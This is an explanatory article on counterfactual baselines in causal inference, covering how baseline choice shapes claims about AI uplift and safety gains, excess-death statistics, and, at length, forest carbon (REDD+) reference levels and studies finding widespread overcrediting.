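# Counterfactual baselines in measuring AI uplift and safety gains

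## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without a given intervention. Anyone who claims that a drug or a law had an effect needs one, because the effect is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines a baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action".

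Claims about AI often take this form. If a developer reports that a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, it is claiming uplift, the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated comparison group. Uplift can be zero or negative. If a developer reports that a training method made its model safer, it is comparing the harm that occurs with the method to the harm that would have occurred without it. In both cases, people can measure only what happened. They have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and how they do so can determine whether the effect looks large, small or absent. The problem is much older than AI, and some of the best evidence about it comes from other fields, notably forest carbon credits, whose sellers are paid for preventing emissions that they say would otherwise have occurred.

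### Why nobody observes the missing outcome

Statisticians usually state the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, takes a unit $u$, such as a person or a plot of land, and two conditions, a treatment $t$ and a control $c$. The unit has two potential outcomes: $Y_t(u)$, the result if it receives the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$, the result if it receives the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

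$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit at the same time. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He gives the example of a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and takes a test at the end. The child could have spent that year on the standard programme instead, but could not have done both, so one of the two scores in the subtraction can never be observed.

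Holland argues that we see only one outcome even when we flick a light switch and seem to see both. We see the light come on, and we assume that the room would have stayed dark if we hadn't flicked the switch. We would trust that assumption much less if the light had been flickering by itself all evening.

The formula also shows that an effect is always relative to some other condition. "Without the new programme" could mean the standard programme, no arithmetic lessons at all or a private tutor, and the effect would be different for each, even with the same child and the same test score. A claim about an effect is therefore incomplete if it doesn't name the comparison, however careful the measurement of the outcome.

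One way forward is to give up on the single child and estimate an average effect over many, since some children can supply the average under treatment and others the average under control. The catch is that the two groups may have differed to begin with. If the treatment adds the same amount $T$ to every child's score, Holland shows that the gap between the groups equals

$$T + \{E(Y_c \mid \text{treated}) - E(Y_c \mid \text{control})\}$$

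where $E$ stands for an average. The term in braces is the gap that would have existed even if no child had taken the new programme. If keener schools adopted the programme first, the term is positive and the raw comparison flatters the programme. Much of the craft of choosing a baseline consists in making that term small, or in arguing convincingly that it is.

### Ways of estimating it

Suppose a household insulates its loft in October and wants to know in spring how much gas it saved. The simplest baseline is a past average, here the mean gas use of the last five winters. That works if gas use this winter would have been similar without the insulation. If the household's gas use was already falling, perhaps because the children were moving out, a projected trend will do better because it extends the decline into the current winter.

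A before-and-after comparison compares the week after the insulation work with the week before. Holland names two assumptions behind it. Temporal stability means that the result under the old condition does not depend on when one measures it. Causal transience means that neither the old condition nor the act of measuring it affects the later result. The household's comparison violates temporal stability because November is colder than October, so the household could easily conclude that insulation increases gas use.

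A landlord with forty similar flats can do better by drawing lots to choose twenty to insulate and keeping the other twenty as a randomised control group. The draw is unrelated to how much gas any tenant burns, so the term in braces is zero on average, although chance can still produce a gap in any one draw.

When random assignment isn't possible, evaluators look for a comparison that resembles the treated case. The household might use a matched control, such as an uninsulated house next door of the same size and age. This assumes what Holland calls unit homogeneity, meaning that the two houses would have burned the same amount of gas under the same conditions. If no single neighbour is similar enough, evaluators can use a synthetic control, a weighted average of several houses that tracks the treated house's past gas use. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*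 (2024), written for UK government departments, describes the result as a "synthetic clone". A related method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the houses' gas use rather than the amounts they used.

The household could also measure from a fixed date, such as the winter of 2019, because a local energy target starts then. That gives the total change since 2019, whatever caused it. Or it could use the best alternative as the baseline, and ask how much gas a new boiler would have saved for the same money.

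The choice of baseline can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees on the measured outcome. Excess deaths, for example, are deaths above the expected number, and that expected number is a counterfactual. Until 2024 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculated it as a simple average of deaths over a recent five-year period. The ONS then switched to a statistical model that accounts for the population's size and age and the trend in death rates, and it published both sets of estimates for the same years.

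| Year | Excess deaths, five-year average | Excess deaths, model with trends |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25,224 | 522 |
| 2019 | 6,006 | −34,408 |
| 2020 | 84,064 | 76,412 |
| 2023 | 31,442 | 10,994 |

The registered deaths are the same in both columns. The UK population was growing and ageing (the number of people aged 70 or over rose by 35.4% between 2006 and 2023), so a plain average of past years set the expected number of deaths too low in most recent years. Under the new model, nearly all the excess for 2018 disappears, and the 2019 figure changes sign. For 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the two methods differ by less than a tenth. A change of baseline may therefore remove or reverse a modest effect while leaving a very large one mostly intact.

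### One outcome under three baselines

In an invented example, each caseworker in a council office closes 40 housing claims a month in the first year, and the number rises by five every year to reach 60 in the fifth. In the sixth year the council gives its staff an AI drafting tool, and the number is 65.

The tool brings a gain of 15 claims, or 30%, over the average of the previous five years, which is 50. It brings no gain over the 65 claims expected from the trend. Now suppose that a neighbouring council with the same history spent the same money on an ordinary set of templates, and its caseworkers closed 78 claims. Compared with the templates, the tool brings a loss of 13 claims, or about 17%.

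People who argue over such figures often confuse two disputes. One is about whether a baseline accurately estimates what it is meant to estimate. The past average and the trend both estimate what the office would have done if it had bought nothing, and they cannot both be right. Here the average is clearly the worse estimate, since caseworkers had not closed as few as 50 claims since the third year. More data on the office's history, or a randomised trial, could settle this dispute.

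The other dispute is about which counterfactual the decision calls for, and more data will not settle it. The figure of 78 says little about whether the tool did anything. It matters a lot to a manager who has yet to choose between the tool and the templates. (It could also be a poor estimate in its own right, for instance if the neighbouring council had easier claims, in which case both disputes arise at once.)

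England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) changed its baseline for excess deaths because it wanted to measure something different, not because the old baseline was wrong. The earlier method measured the impact of one event, the pandemic. To monitor mortality continuously, OHID moved to a baseline that rolls forward every month and draws on the most recent five years, leaving out the worst pandemic months.

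Two figures can also differ without either being wrong. The Continuous Mortality Investigation, an actuarial body, reported that death rates in England and Wales in 2025 were nearly 2% below those of 2024 and almost 7% below the average for 2015–2024 (CMI, 2026). A headline writer could honestly use either figure.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a sound estimate of an effect on a badly chosen outcome measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". The description also applies to a sound estimate that uses a badly chosen comparison. The paper offers a template for claims about AI, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the period and the counterfactual. If an author cannot fill in the counterfactual, it is hard to tell what the claim is about.

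### Control conditions and baselines

AI researchers use the word "baseline" for several things. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two of them in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, an interview study with people who run such trials. A control condition is the comparison group within one study, such as participants who may use the internet but no AI model. A baseline is a reference point for putting results in context and comparing them across studies or over time.

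The distinction matters because the baseline can change even when the control condition is sound. Two trials, run two years apart, might both give their control groups ordinary internet access and both find an uplift of ten percentage points. If search engines had begun to show AI-written answers between the trials, the second control group would have had more help than the first, so the second AI system would have had to be better to produce the same uplift.

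A developer can just as easily make the opposite error by comparing each new model only with the one before. Ten steps of three points each can all look negligible, although together they may amount to thirty points. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an old reference point avoids it, but means comparing new models with conditions under which nobody works any more.

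Evaluators use the word in yet another sense. Frontier Economics uses "baseline" to mean the information that an evaluator collects before an AI system goes into use, such as average performance and staff characteristics. Several of the methods above depend on such data, but the data describe the past and can stand in for the counterfactual only if nothing else would have changed.

### Ratios and differences

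Researchers who agree on a baseline can still compare the outcome with it as a ratio or as a difference, and the two methods can rank results differently. Suppose that 2% of the control group and 6% of the AI group complete a task in one trial, and that the figures are 40% and 60% in another. The success rate triples in the first trial and rises by half in the second. But the gain is 4 percentage points in the first trial and 20 in the second, so among a thousand people who attempt each task, AI access would add 40 successes in the first case and 200 in the second.

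The reversal happens because the ratio divides by the baseline. When the baseline is close to zero, a small absolute change produces a large ratio, and a small error in the baseline can change that ratio substantially. If the true control rate in the first trial were 3% rather than 2%, the threefold increase would become twofold, while the difference would fall only from 4 percentage points to 3. Very large ratios for rare outcomes are therefore worth checking against the underlying counts.

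Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. A filter that cuts the success rate of attacks on a model from 40% to 20% halves the successes and raises the failure rate from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. The difference is 20 percentage points either way. A proportional effect may carry over better to a population with a different starting rate, but a reader who has only the ratio cannot work out the number of extra successes or failures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks researchers to report effects in their original units as well as in standardised measures such as odds ratios.

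### Choosing the baseline after seeing the result

Even statisticians with no obvious stake in the answer have to choose among defensible baselines. In *Excess deaths*, an account of planned changes to the ONS method, Nafilyan (2025) writes that there is no single "true" measure of excess deaths. The ONS considered estimating expected deaths from more than five years of data but decided against it after advice from a review panel.

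Someone who gains from a large effect may have several baselines to choose from. Each baseline yields an estimate equal to the true effect plus some error. If the errors average zero, a claimant who commits to one baseline in advance will be right on average, but one who computes several estimates and reports the largest will tend to overstate the effect, because the largest estimate is likely to have an error in the claimant's favour. This bias can arise even when the claimant falsifies nothing and sincerely believes the reasons for the final choice.

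Suppose the council's drafting tool has no effect, and each candidate baseline has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 claims a month. The best-looking of three baselines will then show an average gain of about 8.5 claims a month, and the best-looking of ten about 15. Real baselines draw on overlapping data and their errors tend to move together, so the gain is overstated by less, but it is still overstated.

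Selection can also happen after the analysis. If journals or customers mainly notice large effects, the published estimates will be too large on average, even when every team fixed its baseline beforehand. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when researchers repeat social and behavioural science studies with new data, they typically find effects less than half the original size. Baseline choice is only one possible reason for this shrinkage, and probably not the main one in randomised trials, where the design already supplies the comparison. It can affect the estimate more when the claimant builds the counterfactual from historical data.

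Incentives can also bias the choice of baseline in the opposite direction. A company that wants to show its model adds little risk has a reason to prefer a baseline that already includes most of that risk.

The obvious safeguard is to document exactly what business as usual consists of before the AI system arrives, as Frontier Economics advises departments to do. This is good advice, but the world may then change in ways that nobody planned for. For example, ONS excluded from its new model's baseline the months in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of registered deaths, a rule that no one would have written in 2019. Such a late revision can improve an estimate, but it is much harder to trust when the person making it earns more from one answer than from another.

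## How forest carbon accounting sets reference levels

REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) schemes pay people to keep forests standing. The plus sign covers related work such as conservation and the regrowth of damaged forest. Some schemes pay governments, and others support individual projects that sell credits to companies wanting to offset their own emissions. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) traces the idea to UN climate talks in 2005 and reports that REDD+ projects now supply the largest share of credits in the voluntary market.

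Project developers usually calculate their own baselines, and a higher baseline lets them sell more credits. This gives them a financial stake in the result that the statisticians at the ONS did not have. Under the rules of Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme in the voluntary carbon market, a developer and its local partners study deforestation in and around the project area and estimate how much forest would have disappeared without the project. An accredited auditor checks the estimate before Verra registers the project.

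### From hectares to credits

A reference level is the quantity of emissions expected without the programme. Governments tend to use that term, while project developers speak of a baseline. The number of credits is

$$\text{Credits} = (E_{\text{reference}} - E_{\text{observed}}) - L - R$$

where $L$ is a deduction for leakage and $R$ is a deduction for the risk of reversal. Leakage occurs when a project pushes clearing elsewhere, for instance when loggers who can no longer enter one valley move into the next. Reversal occurs when protected trees burn, or someone fells them, after a buyer has already used the credits to offset its emissions.

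Schemes commonly handle reversal by holding back some credits in a shared reserve, or buffer pool. The UN carbon market adopted such a rule in October 2026 for efficient cookstoves, which earn credits because households cut less wood for fuel. Developers must reserve at least 9% of the credits that come from preserved wood, even at the lowest risk level, according to UA.News' *UN introduces carbon credit reserve for clean cookstove projects*, which relays a Climate Home News report.

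The reference level usually matters much more than either deduction. Imagine a project that protects 100,000 hectares of forest, each of which would release 500 tonnes of CO2 if someone cleared it. Satellite images show that the project area lost 400 hectares this year, so observed emissions are 200,000 tonnes. Before deductions, three plausible baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Expected loss (hectares) | Reference emissions (tonnes) | Credits |
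|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past years | 1,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Rising trend | 1,600 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Similar areas outside the project | 500 | 250,000 | 50,000 |

The highest baseline is about three times the lowest but yields twelve times as many credits, because credits are the difference between the baseline and what actually happened. When that difference is small, even a small error in the baseline makes a large share of the credits wrong. A baseline 10% too high would mean that a sixth of the project's credits were claimed in error if it came from the past average, and half if it came from similar areas.

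A reduction is additional if it would not have occurred without the project that claims it. If the similar areas correctly show what would have happened without the project, then the project saved 100 hectares, and a developer who used the past average would receive 250,000 credits too many. Issuing credits for more reductions than a project caused is called overcrediting.

Verra issues credits only after an auditor has verified how much forest was lost. This protects buyers from paying for forest protection that failed. However, that loss is subtracted from a baseline that is still a forecast the developer made before the project began.

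### Averages, trends and adjustments

A historical average depends on which years the analyst chooses. Suppose that annual losses in forest comparable to the invented project were 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 hectares per 100,000 over the last five years. The five-year average is 1,000, but the average for the last three years is 1,200, which would earn the project 400,000 credits rather than 300,000.

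An average of past deforestation is appealing because anyone with the same satellite images can check it, and it leaves little to dispute once a rule fixes the years. But on a frontier where more settlers arrive each year, it will give a successful project too little credit, because deforestation would have risen without the project.

Projecting the trend deals with that problem. In the example, the loss rose by 200 hectares a year, so the forecast for the sixth year is 1,600 hectares. But projecting a trend becomes more problematic over longer periods. If the line is extended for ten years, the expected loss reaches 3,400 hectares in the final year and totals 25,000 hectares, a quarter of the forest. Using the average would give a total of 10,000 hectares.

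Certifiers restrict the use of trends. Of the four Verra-approved baseline methodologies that West and colleagues examined, one requires developers who project a rising trend to use the lower end of the forecast's 95% confidence interval. Another accepts a trend only if it explains at least 75% of the variation in past losses, but also lets developers instead multiply the forest cleared per person by a forecast of population growth. These tests screen out badly fitting models, but they can't show that whatever drove clearing in the past will continue.

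Governments sometimes adjust a historical average for national circumstances, meaning changes that the historical record doesn't contain. For example, a peace agreement might reopen land that fighting had closed to farmers, or a new road might reach a remote province. The unadjusted average would then be a poor forecast. But the adjustment requires judgement, and a government that expects payment has more reason to look for circumstances that raise the reference level than for those that lower it.

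### Choosing a reference region

The history of a project's own land is seldom useful for setting a baseline. Verra requires the project area to be fully forested on the start date, so recent forest loss inside the boundary is zero or close to it. Averaging those losses would imply that the forest faced no threat. The developer instead measures losses across a wider reference region with similar features and applies the result to the project.

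In two of the four methodologies that West and colleagues studied, developers scale the reference region's forest loss to the project in proportion to area. If a region of 500,000 hectares lost 5,000 hectares a year, or 1%, the expected loss for a project of 100,000 hectares is 1,000 hectares a year. If the developer redraws the region at the same size to include land along a new highway, and the new region lost 8,000 hectares a year, the expected loss rises to 1,600. For a project that actually loses 400 hectares a year, the credited reduction doubles from 600 hectares to 1,200.

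The rules limit this freedom to varying degrees. One methodology generally requires features of the region such as slope and elevation to be within 10% of those in the project area, while another sets no numerical range. One methodology allows a region as small as the project itself, whereas another suggests a region 20 to 40 times as large for projects under 100,000 hectares.

The other two methodologies, which are more popular, add a map of deforestation risk. The developer uses the relationship between past clearing and factors such as distance from roads and rivers to give every patch of forest in the region a risk score, then assigns the forecast losses to the riskiest patches first. The project's baseline includes only the losses assigned inside its boundary. If a fifth of the forecast 5,000 hectares falls inside, the baseline is again 1,000 hectares. It doubles if the map places two-fifths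 there. If the map places none there, the baseline is zero and the project has no credits to sell.

Developers must prepare several maps and choose the one that performs best when tested against past clearing. But West and colleagues point out that different algorithms can produce equally valid maps that contradict one another, which they argue gives developers extra opportunities for gaming. They also constructed baselines for four operating projects using the assumptions of all four methodologies. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. Part of that spread could reflect a poor match between a methodology and a site. But a buyer who sees only the number of credits can't tell whether they were calculated from a high or low baseline.

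Developers' local knowledge is a good reason to let them choose the region. Verra stresses that clearing depends on local farming practices, forest type and access to markets, which developers learn about through extensive work on the ground. A distant analyst with satellite images may treat two forests as alike when cattle ranchers are approaching only one of them. But developers also gain the most from a high estimate.

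Instead of forecasting the baseline, an analyst can measure forest loss in similar areas outside the project while the project is running. The lowest figure in the table is based on these matched controls. If a fall in beef prices slows clearing everywhere, the baseline falls too. West and colleagues regard this method as best practice, and researchers who have used it have generally found much smaller reductions than projects claimed.

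### National and jurisdiction-wide levels

A government can also set one reference level for a whole province or country. It adds up the emissions from forest loss across the territory over a past period, takes an average or makes an adjusted forecast, and compares later emissions with the result. It may keep the payments or give each project inside the territory a share of the reference level, an arrangement called nesting.

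*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) describes several advantages of jurisdictional baselines. Officials could update them more often than projects do, and developers would have less room to inflate them. A jurisdictional baseline may also reflect the government's own efforts to control clearing, which makes it harder for a private project to take credit for public policy. Leakage is also easier to handle, because clearing that moves elsewhere within the jurisdiction still counts toward the total.

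But the wider boundary doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the government sells the credits. A well-run project can also go unpaid because clearing rose elsewhere in the province. A jurisdictional forecast may still miss changes in prices or politics after officials set it.

Under the UN climate convention, countries that seek payment for results submit national forest reference levels, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per year. They may start with a level for part of their territory as an interim step. Countries should take historical data into account and may adjust for national circumstances. A team of experts then assesses the data and methods for transparency and consistency. This technical assessment does not certify that the reference level is the most likely counterfactual or that a carbon market should accept it.

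Countries with much forest and little deforestation, such as Guyana and Suriname, can earn few credits when the reference level is a historical average. Imagine a country with 10 million hectares of forest that loses 5,000 hectares a year. At 500 tonnes per hectare, it could earn at most 2.5 million credits a year, and only by ending deforestation completely. A neighbour with the same area of forest but losses of 100,000 hectares a year could earn 5 million by cutting those losses by a tenth.

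Some crediting programmes therefore let such countries set a reference level above their historical average, often by adding a capped allowance that depends on how much carbon their forests hold. If the allowance were 0.1% of the forest's carbon a year, the first country would gain another 5 million credits without changing anything it does. Supporters argue that past averages reward countries for having destroyed forest, and that loggers and miners may turn to intact forests once other countries tighten their rules. The second argument is about the counterfactual, and evidence of new roads or mining concessions could support it. The first is about fairness, and may be a good reason to pay a country for looking after its forest. But it doesn't show that the forest would otherwise have disappeared, so credits issued on that ground alone are a weak basis for offsetting emissions.

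### How long the baseline lasts

Voluntary projects tend to fix their baselines for ten years, and West and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason those baselines go wrong. They cite Brazil, where government action greatly reduced forest loss between 2004 and 2012. Project baselines there drew on the high rates from before 2004, so projects could appear to have caused reductions that public policy had probably already achieved.

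Shorter periods would let baselines reflect new information, but forest countries and investors have reasons to want a fixed figure. A developer has to pay rangers and compensate farmers for years before it has many credits to sell. With a fixed baseline of 1,000 hectares, it knows that holding losses to 400 will earn 300,000 credits a year. If the baseline instead tracks losses in similar areas, a drop in beef prices could lower it from 1,000 hectares to 500. The project would then earn five-sixths less for holding its losses to 400, even though the rangers did the same work. A finance ministry deciding whether to turn down a mining concession faces the same uncertainty.

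This is a strong argument for giving forest countries a predictable income, but a weaker one for giving them a predictable number of credits. If clearing would have halved anyway, the project prevented fewer emissions, and a fixed baseline only passes the error to whoever relies on the credits. Funders could make income predictable in other ways, such as by covering the rangers' costs regardless of the baseline.

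### Baselines below business as usual

Earlier carbon markets mostly set baselines at business as usual, the emissions level that would occur without the project. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a UN carbon market that requires crediting baselines to be lower than a conservative estimate of business as usual. The UN climate body, UNFCCC, sets out the details in its standard *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which took effect on 16 May 2025. Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* (2025) reports that governments recognised the standard at the COP30 climate summit that November. In Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025), Martin Hession of the market's Supervisory Body calls the baseline standard and its companion on additionality "quite radical and different".

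The companion standard determines whether a project may earn credits, and the baseline determines how many. Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* explains that developers can use an investment analysis to show that their project would not be viable without revenue from credits. A landfill operator who could make a good profit by burning waste gas for electricity would have trouble passing this test.

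UNFCCC allows three starting points for the baseline. A methodology can use the emissions of the best available technology that is economically feasible, or a benchmark that averages the best-performing comparable activities, at most the top 20%. Where data on similar activities are scarce, it can use actual or historical emissions, but must then adjust the baseline downward from the first year. The developer normally calculates this adjustment in two ways and uses whichever gives the lower baseline.

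The market's early methodologies cover landfill gas, renewable electricity and cookstoves, but the hypothetical forest can illustrate the arithmetic. Its historical baseline is 500,000 tonnes, and the developer expects emissions of 200,000 tonnes with the project.

- The minimum adjustment is 10% of the gap between those two figures (not 10% of the whole baseline). The gap is 300,000 tonnes, so the baseline falls by 30,000 to 470,000.
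- The uncertainty adjustment moves the baseline to the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. If that is 20% below the central estimate, the baseline falls to 400,000.

The developer must use a baseline of 400,000 tonnes, which leaves 200,000 credits instead of 300,000 before other deductions. The adjustment must then grow each year by at least 1% of the starting year's baseline emissions, here 5,000 tonnes, although a methodology may apply the increase in steps of up to three years. By the sixth year the baseline would be no higher than 375,000 tonnes. Baselines that start from the best technology or a benchmark are already demanding, so they have no adjustment in the first year, but they too must normally fall from the second year on. The Supervisory Body can grant exemptions to these two types, for example where the adjustment would leave a project with no reductions to claim.

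Developers must also estimate business as usual. Where several scenarios are plausible, the UNFCCC requires the most conservative one. The estimate must include policies that are active or due to start during the crediting period, except those that rely on the carbon market itself. Developers then apply the same kind of reduction for uncertainty to this estimate. They repeat the comparison after the fact for each year, and if business as usual is lower than the adjusted baseline, it becomes the crediting baseline for that year.

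This last check probably matters more than the fixed percentages. If the developer had started from the rising trend of 1,600 hectares, the 10% rule alone would have reduced its credits only from 600,000 to 540,000, compared with about 50,000 based on similar areas. Estimating business as usual each year with data from those areas would have removed most of the excess. The standard lets a methodology keep some parameters fixed for the whole crediting period, so how well the check works will depend on which ones developers must update.

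The standard may change again. In July 2026 UNFCCC published a draft second version that would extend the rules to programmes made up of many small projects but leave the downward adjustment unchanged. Later that month the Supervisory Body asked its experts to include the "relative downward adjustment" from its new renewable electricity methodology in a future revision, according to UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026).

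Many governments think the rules are already too strict. At the COP31 summit in November 2026, the least developed countries and a group that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia complained that the combined requirements could prevent projects from going ahead. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules* describes a proposal for the Supervisory Body to assess how its cautious assumptions together affect the number and price of credits, to avoid an "excessive accumulation of conservative adjustments". Environmental groups opposed any loosening of the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates later adopted guidance on the Paris Agreement's carbon markets.

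The complaint is somewhat fair when it comes from an honest developer. In the invented forest, a developer who really had prevented 300,000 tonnes of emissions would receive at most 200,000 credits, and fewer each year. The complaint is much weaker if the developer's unadjusted baseline was too high, and we can't tell from the number of credits alone which kind of developer is complaining.

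## Forest carbon claims checked against control areas

Researchers can check whether a project sold more credits than it earned by comparing it with similar forest that had no project. Several teams have done this for REDD+ projects certified under Verra's rules, mostly with synthetic controls. They found that many projects slowed deforestation, but that developers' baselines were usually far too high. Critics with ties to the carbon market reply that the researchers chose poor control areas and unsuitable satellite data. Some of these criticisms are right, but most of the credits remain unjustified even after accounting for them.

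### Building a synthetic control

The analyst starts with a donor pool, meaning areas of land that could have hosted a project but didn't. She chooses variables that affect clearing, such as slope and distance from towns, and discards areas that differ too much from the project. A computer then searches for weights $w_j$, none of them negative and together adding up to one, that make the average of the remaining areas resemble the project and follow its history of forest loss. The estimated loss without the project in year $t$ is

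$$\hat{D}_t = \sum_j w_j D_{jt}$$

where $D_{jt}$ is the forest that area $j$ lost in that year.

Suppose the invented project of 100,000 hectares lost 200 hectares two years before it began and 300 the year before. Area A lost 100 and then 200 hectares, and area B lost 400 and then 500. A weight of two-thirds on A and one-third on B reproduces the project's history exactly. If A loses 300 hectares in the project's first year and B loses 900, the synthetic control loses 500. The project itself loses 400, so its estimated effect is 100 hectares of avoided loss.

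With two areas and two years, such a good fit could easily be luck. Researchers therefore run a backtest, in which they choose the weights using only the first half of the years before the project and check whether the synthetic control still tracks the project area in the second half. They also run placebo tests, in which they pretend that each untreated area in the pool had a project, build a synthetic control for it and record any later gap between the two. Since there was no project, these gaps are noise, and a real project's gap is only convincing if it is larger than nearly all of them.

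### Twelve projects in the Brazilian Amazon

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues applied the method to 12 projects that aimed to curb unplanned clearing. Brazil has a register of rural properties, so most of the donor areas could be real landholdings. The researchers looked for properties with at least 90% forest cover, preferably in the same state as the project and within 25% of its size, and widened the search when the match was poor. They compared a project in an indigenous territory with other indigenous territories, and one in a sustainable-use reserve with other such reserves. The matching variables included soil quality, distance from roads and land use within 10 kilometres.

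The backtest worked reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. Only four projects had consistently less forest loss than their synthetic controls, and only at one, Maísa, was the gap larger than expected by chance from the placebo tests. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits issued by 2017 may not have represented a real reduction.

The other 11 projects may still have achieved something, since the researchers used a strict 99% confidence interval and some projects had not been running for long. The comparison of baselines is more damaging, because 11 of the 12 developers had forecast more clearing than later occurred in the synthetic controls. The exception was the Suruí project, whose baseline came from a simulation model built with local people rather than from past clearing rates. This is weak evidence in favor of such models, because Suruí was also one of the two projects that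 did badly in the backtest.

Much of the gap between the baselines and the controls has an innocent explanation, which is that government action reduced forest clearing after 2004. The projects began from 2008 onwards, and their baselines commonly used the average clearing over the previous ten years, which often still included some of the years with the most clearing.

If a region lost 1,000 hectares of forest a year for five years, and better policing then cut the annual loss by 100 hectares each year until it reached 500, its ten-year average would be 850 hectares. With that average as the baseline, and clearing steady at 500 hectares, a developer who does nothing can claim to have saved 350 hectares every year. The same rule can give a good project too few credits if clearing rises sharply after the baseline years, as it did again in the Brazilian Amazon in 2019.

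### Other countries and larger samples

Brazil may have been a special case, so in 2023 West and colleagues studied projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, none of which had seen a national fall in deforestation like Brazil's. These countries also lacked a property register like Brazil's, so for each project the researchers placed 1,000 circles of the project's size at random across the country. They kept the circles whose surroundings had lost forest at a similar rate to the project's surroundings before the project began.

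After dropping poor matches, the researchers had 26 sites. Eight showed some evidence of reduced deforestation in the published version of the paper (six in the preprint). For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only about 6% of them. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, nearly three times the reductions the researchers found.

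West and colleagues also compared operating projects with sites that later became projects. This check is useful because developers don't choose sites at random, and future project sites may share the features that attracted developers to the existing ones, including features that no map records. The average effects in this comparison were close to zero and not statistically significant.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (*Science*, 2025), Tang and colleagues studied a larger sample of 52 initiatives, which they divided into 66 units. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, 19% met their reported emissions targets. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* (2025) reports that 21 units, or 32%, had significantly less deforestation than their controls, while 17% had more. Actual forest preservation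 backed only 13.2% of the credits.

The 32% and the 19% measure different things. A project can protect a lot of forest and still miss its target if the developer claimed that nearly all of it would soon be lost.

The broadest evidence comes from *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which combined six evaluations of 44 projects, including the three studies above. It found that 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, but that the developers together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

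| Study | Sample | Reductions beyond chance | Share of the claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2020) | 12 projects, Brazil | 1 of 12 | No overall figure |
| West and colleagues (2023) | 26 sites, six countries | 8 of 26 | About 6% of forecast credits |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 66 units, 52 initiatives | 21 of 66 | 13.2% of credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 44 projects, six evaluations | 12 of the 42 testable | About 9% of claimed hectares |

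The average project's claim was 4.1 times too high, compared with 10.7 times for all projects combined. The total is worse partly because a few very large projects dominate it. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine biggest issuers, the remaining projects had overclaimed about fourfold. The average also excludes projects that lost more forest than their controls, because a ratio makes no sense for them. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru received fewer credits than they had earned.

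### Honest errors and convenient choices

A baseline can turn out far too high even if the developer was honest. Someone forecasting deforestation in the Amazon in 2003 could hardly have known how well the government's crackdown would work. By 2010 clearing had been falling for years, so it is less clear that a high forecast made then was an honest mistake. But Verra's methodologies generally built baselines on about ten years of regional history, so a developer who followed the usual practice could still have ended up with a baseline that was too high.

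West and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the baseline errors in the six countries where deforestation did not fall as it did in Brazil. Developers may have relied too heavily on alarming past trends. The ten-year life of a baseline may have discouraged them from adjusting it to new conditions. Or they may have inflated it to sell more credits. We can't infer the cause from the size of the error, so it is more useful to ask what a developer could have known at the time.

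Swinfield and colleagues mapped the reference areas of 17 projects. These areas tended to be less forested and easier to reach than the projects, both of which usually mean a higher risk of clearing. One project in Peru was 95% forested at the start, and the average travel time to the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, was 25.5 hours. Its reference area, just outside the project boundary, was 78% forested at the start of the reference period, and the travel time was 13.8 hours. These differences already existed when the developer drew the map, so a later change of policy can't explain them.

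For most projects, the methodology that the developer used gave a substantial overestimate, although more credible alternatives were available. At four projects, one of Verra's approved methodologies gave results not significantly different from the independent estimates.

This is good evidence that flexible rules and a financial incentive pushed baselines upwards, but weaker evidence that any particular developer cheated. A developer with a remote, untouched forest has to find a comparison region with some recorded clearing, and clearing tends to happen near roads, so even an honest choice could inflate the baseline. To show deliberate inflation in a single case, we would want something like a draft in which the developer calculated several baselines and discarded the low ones.

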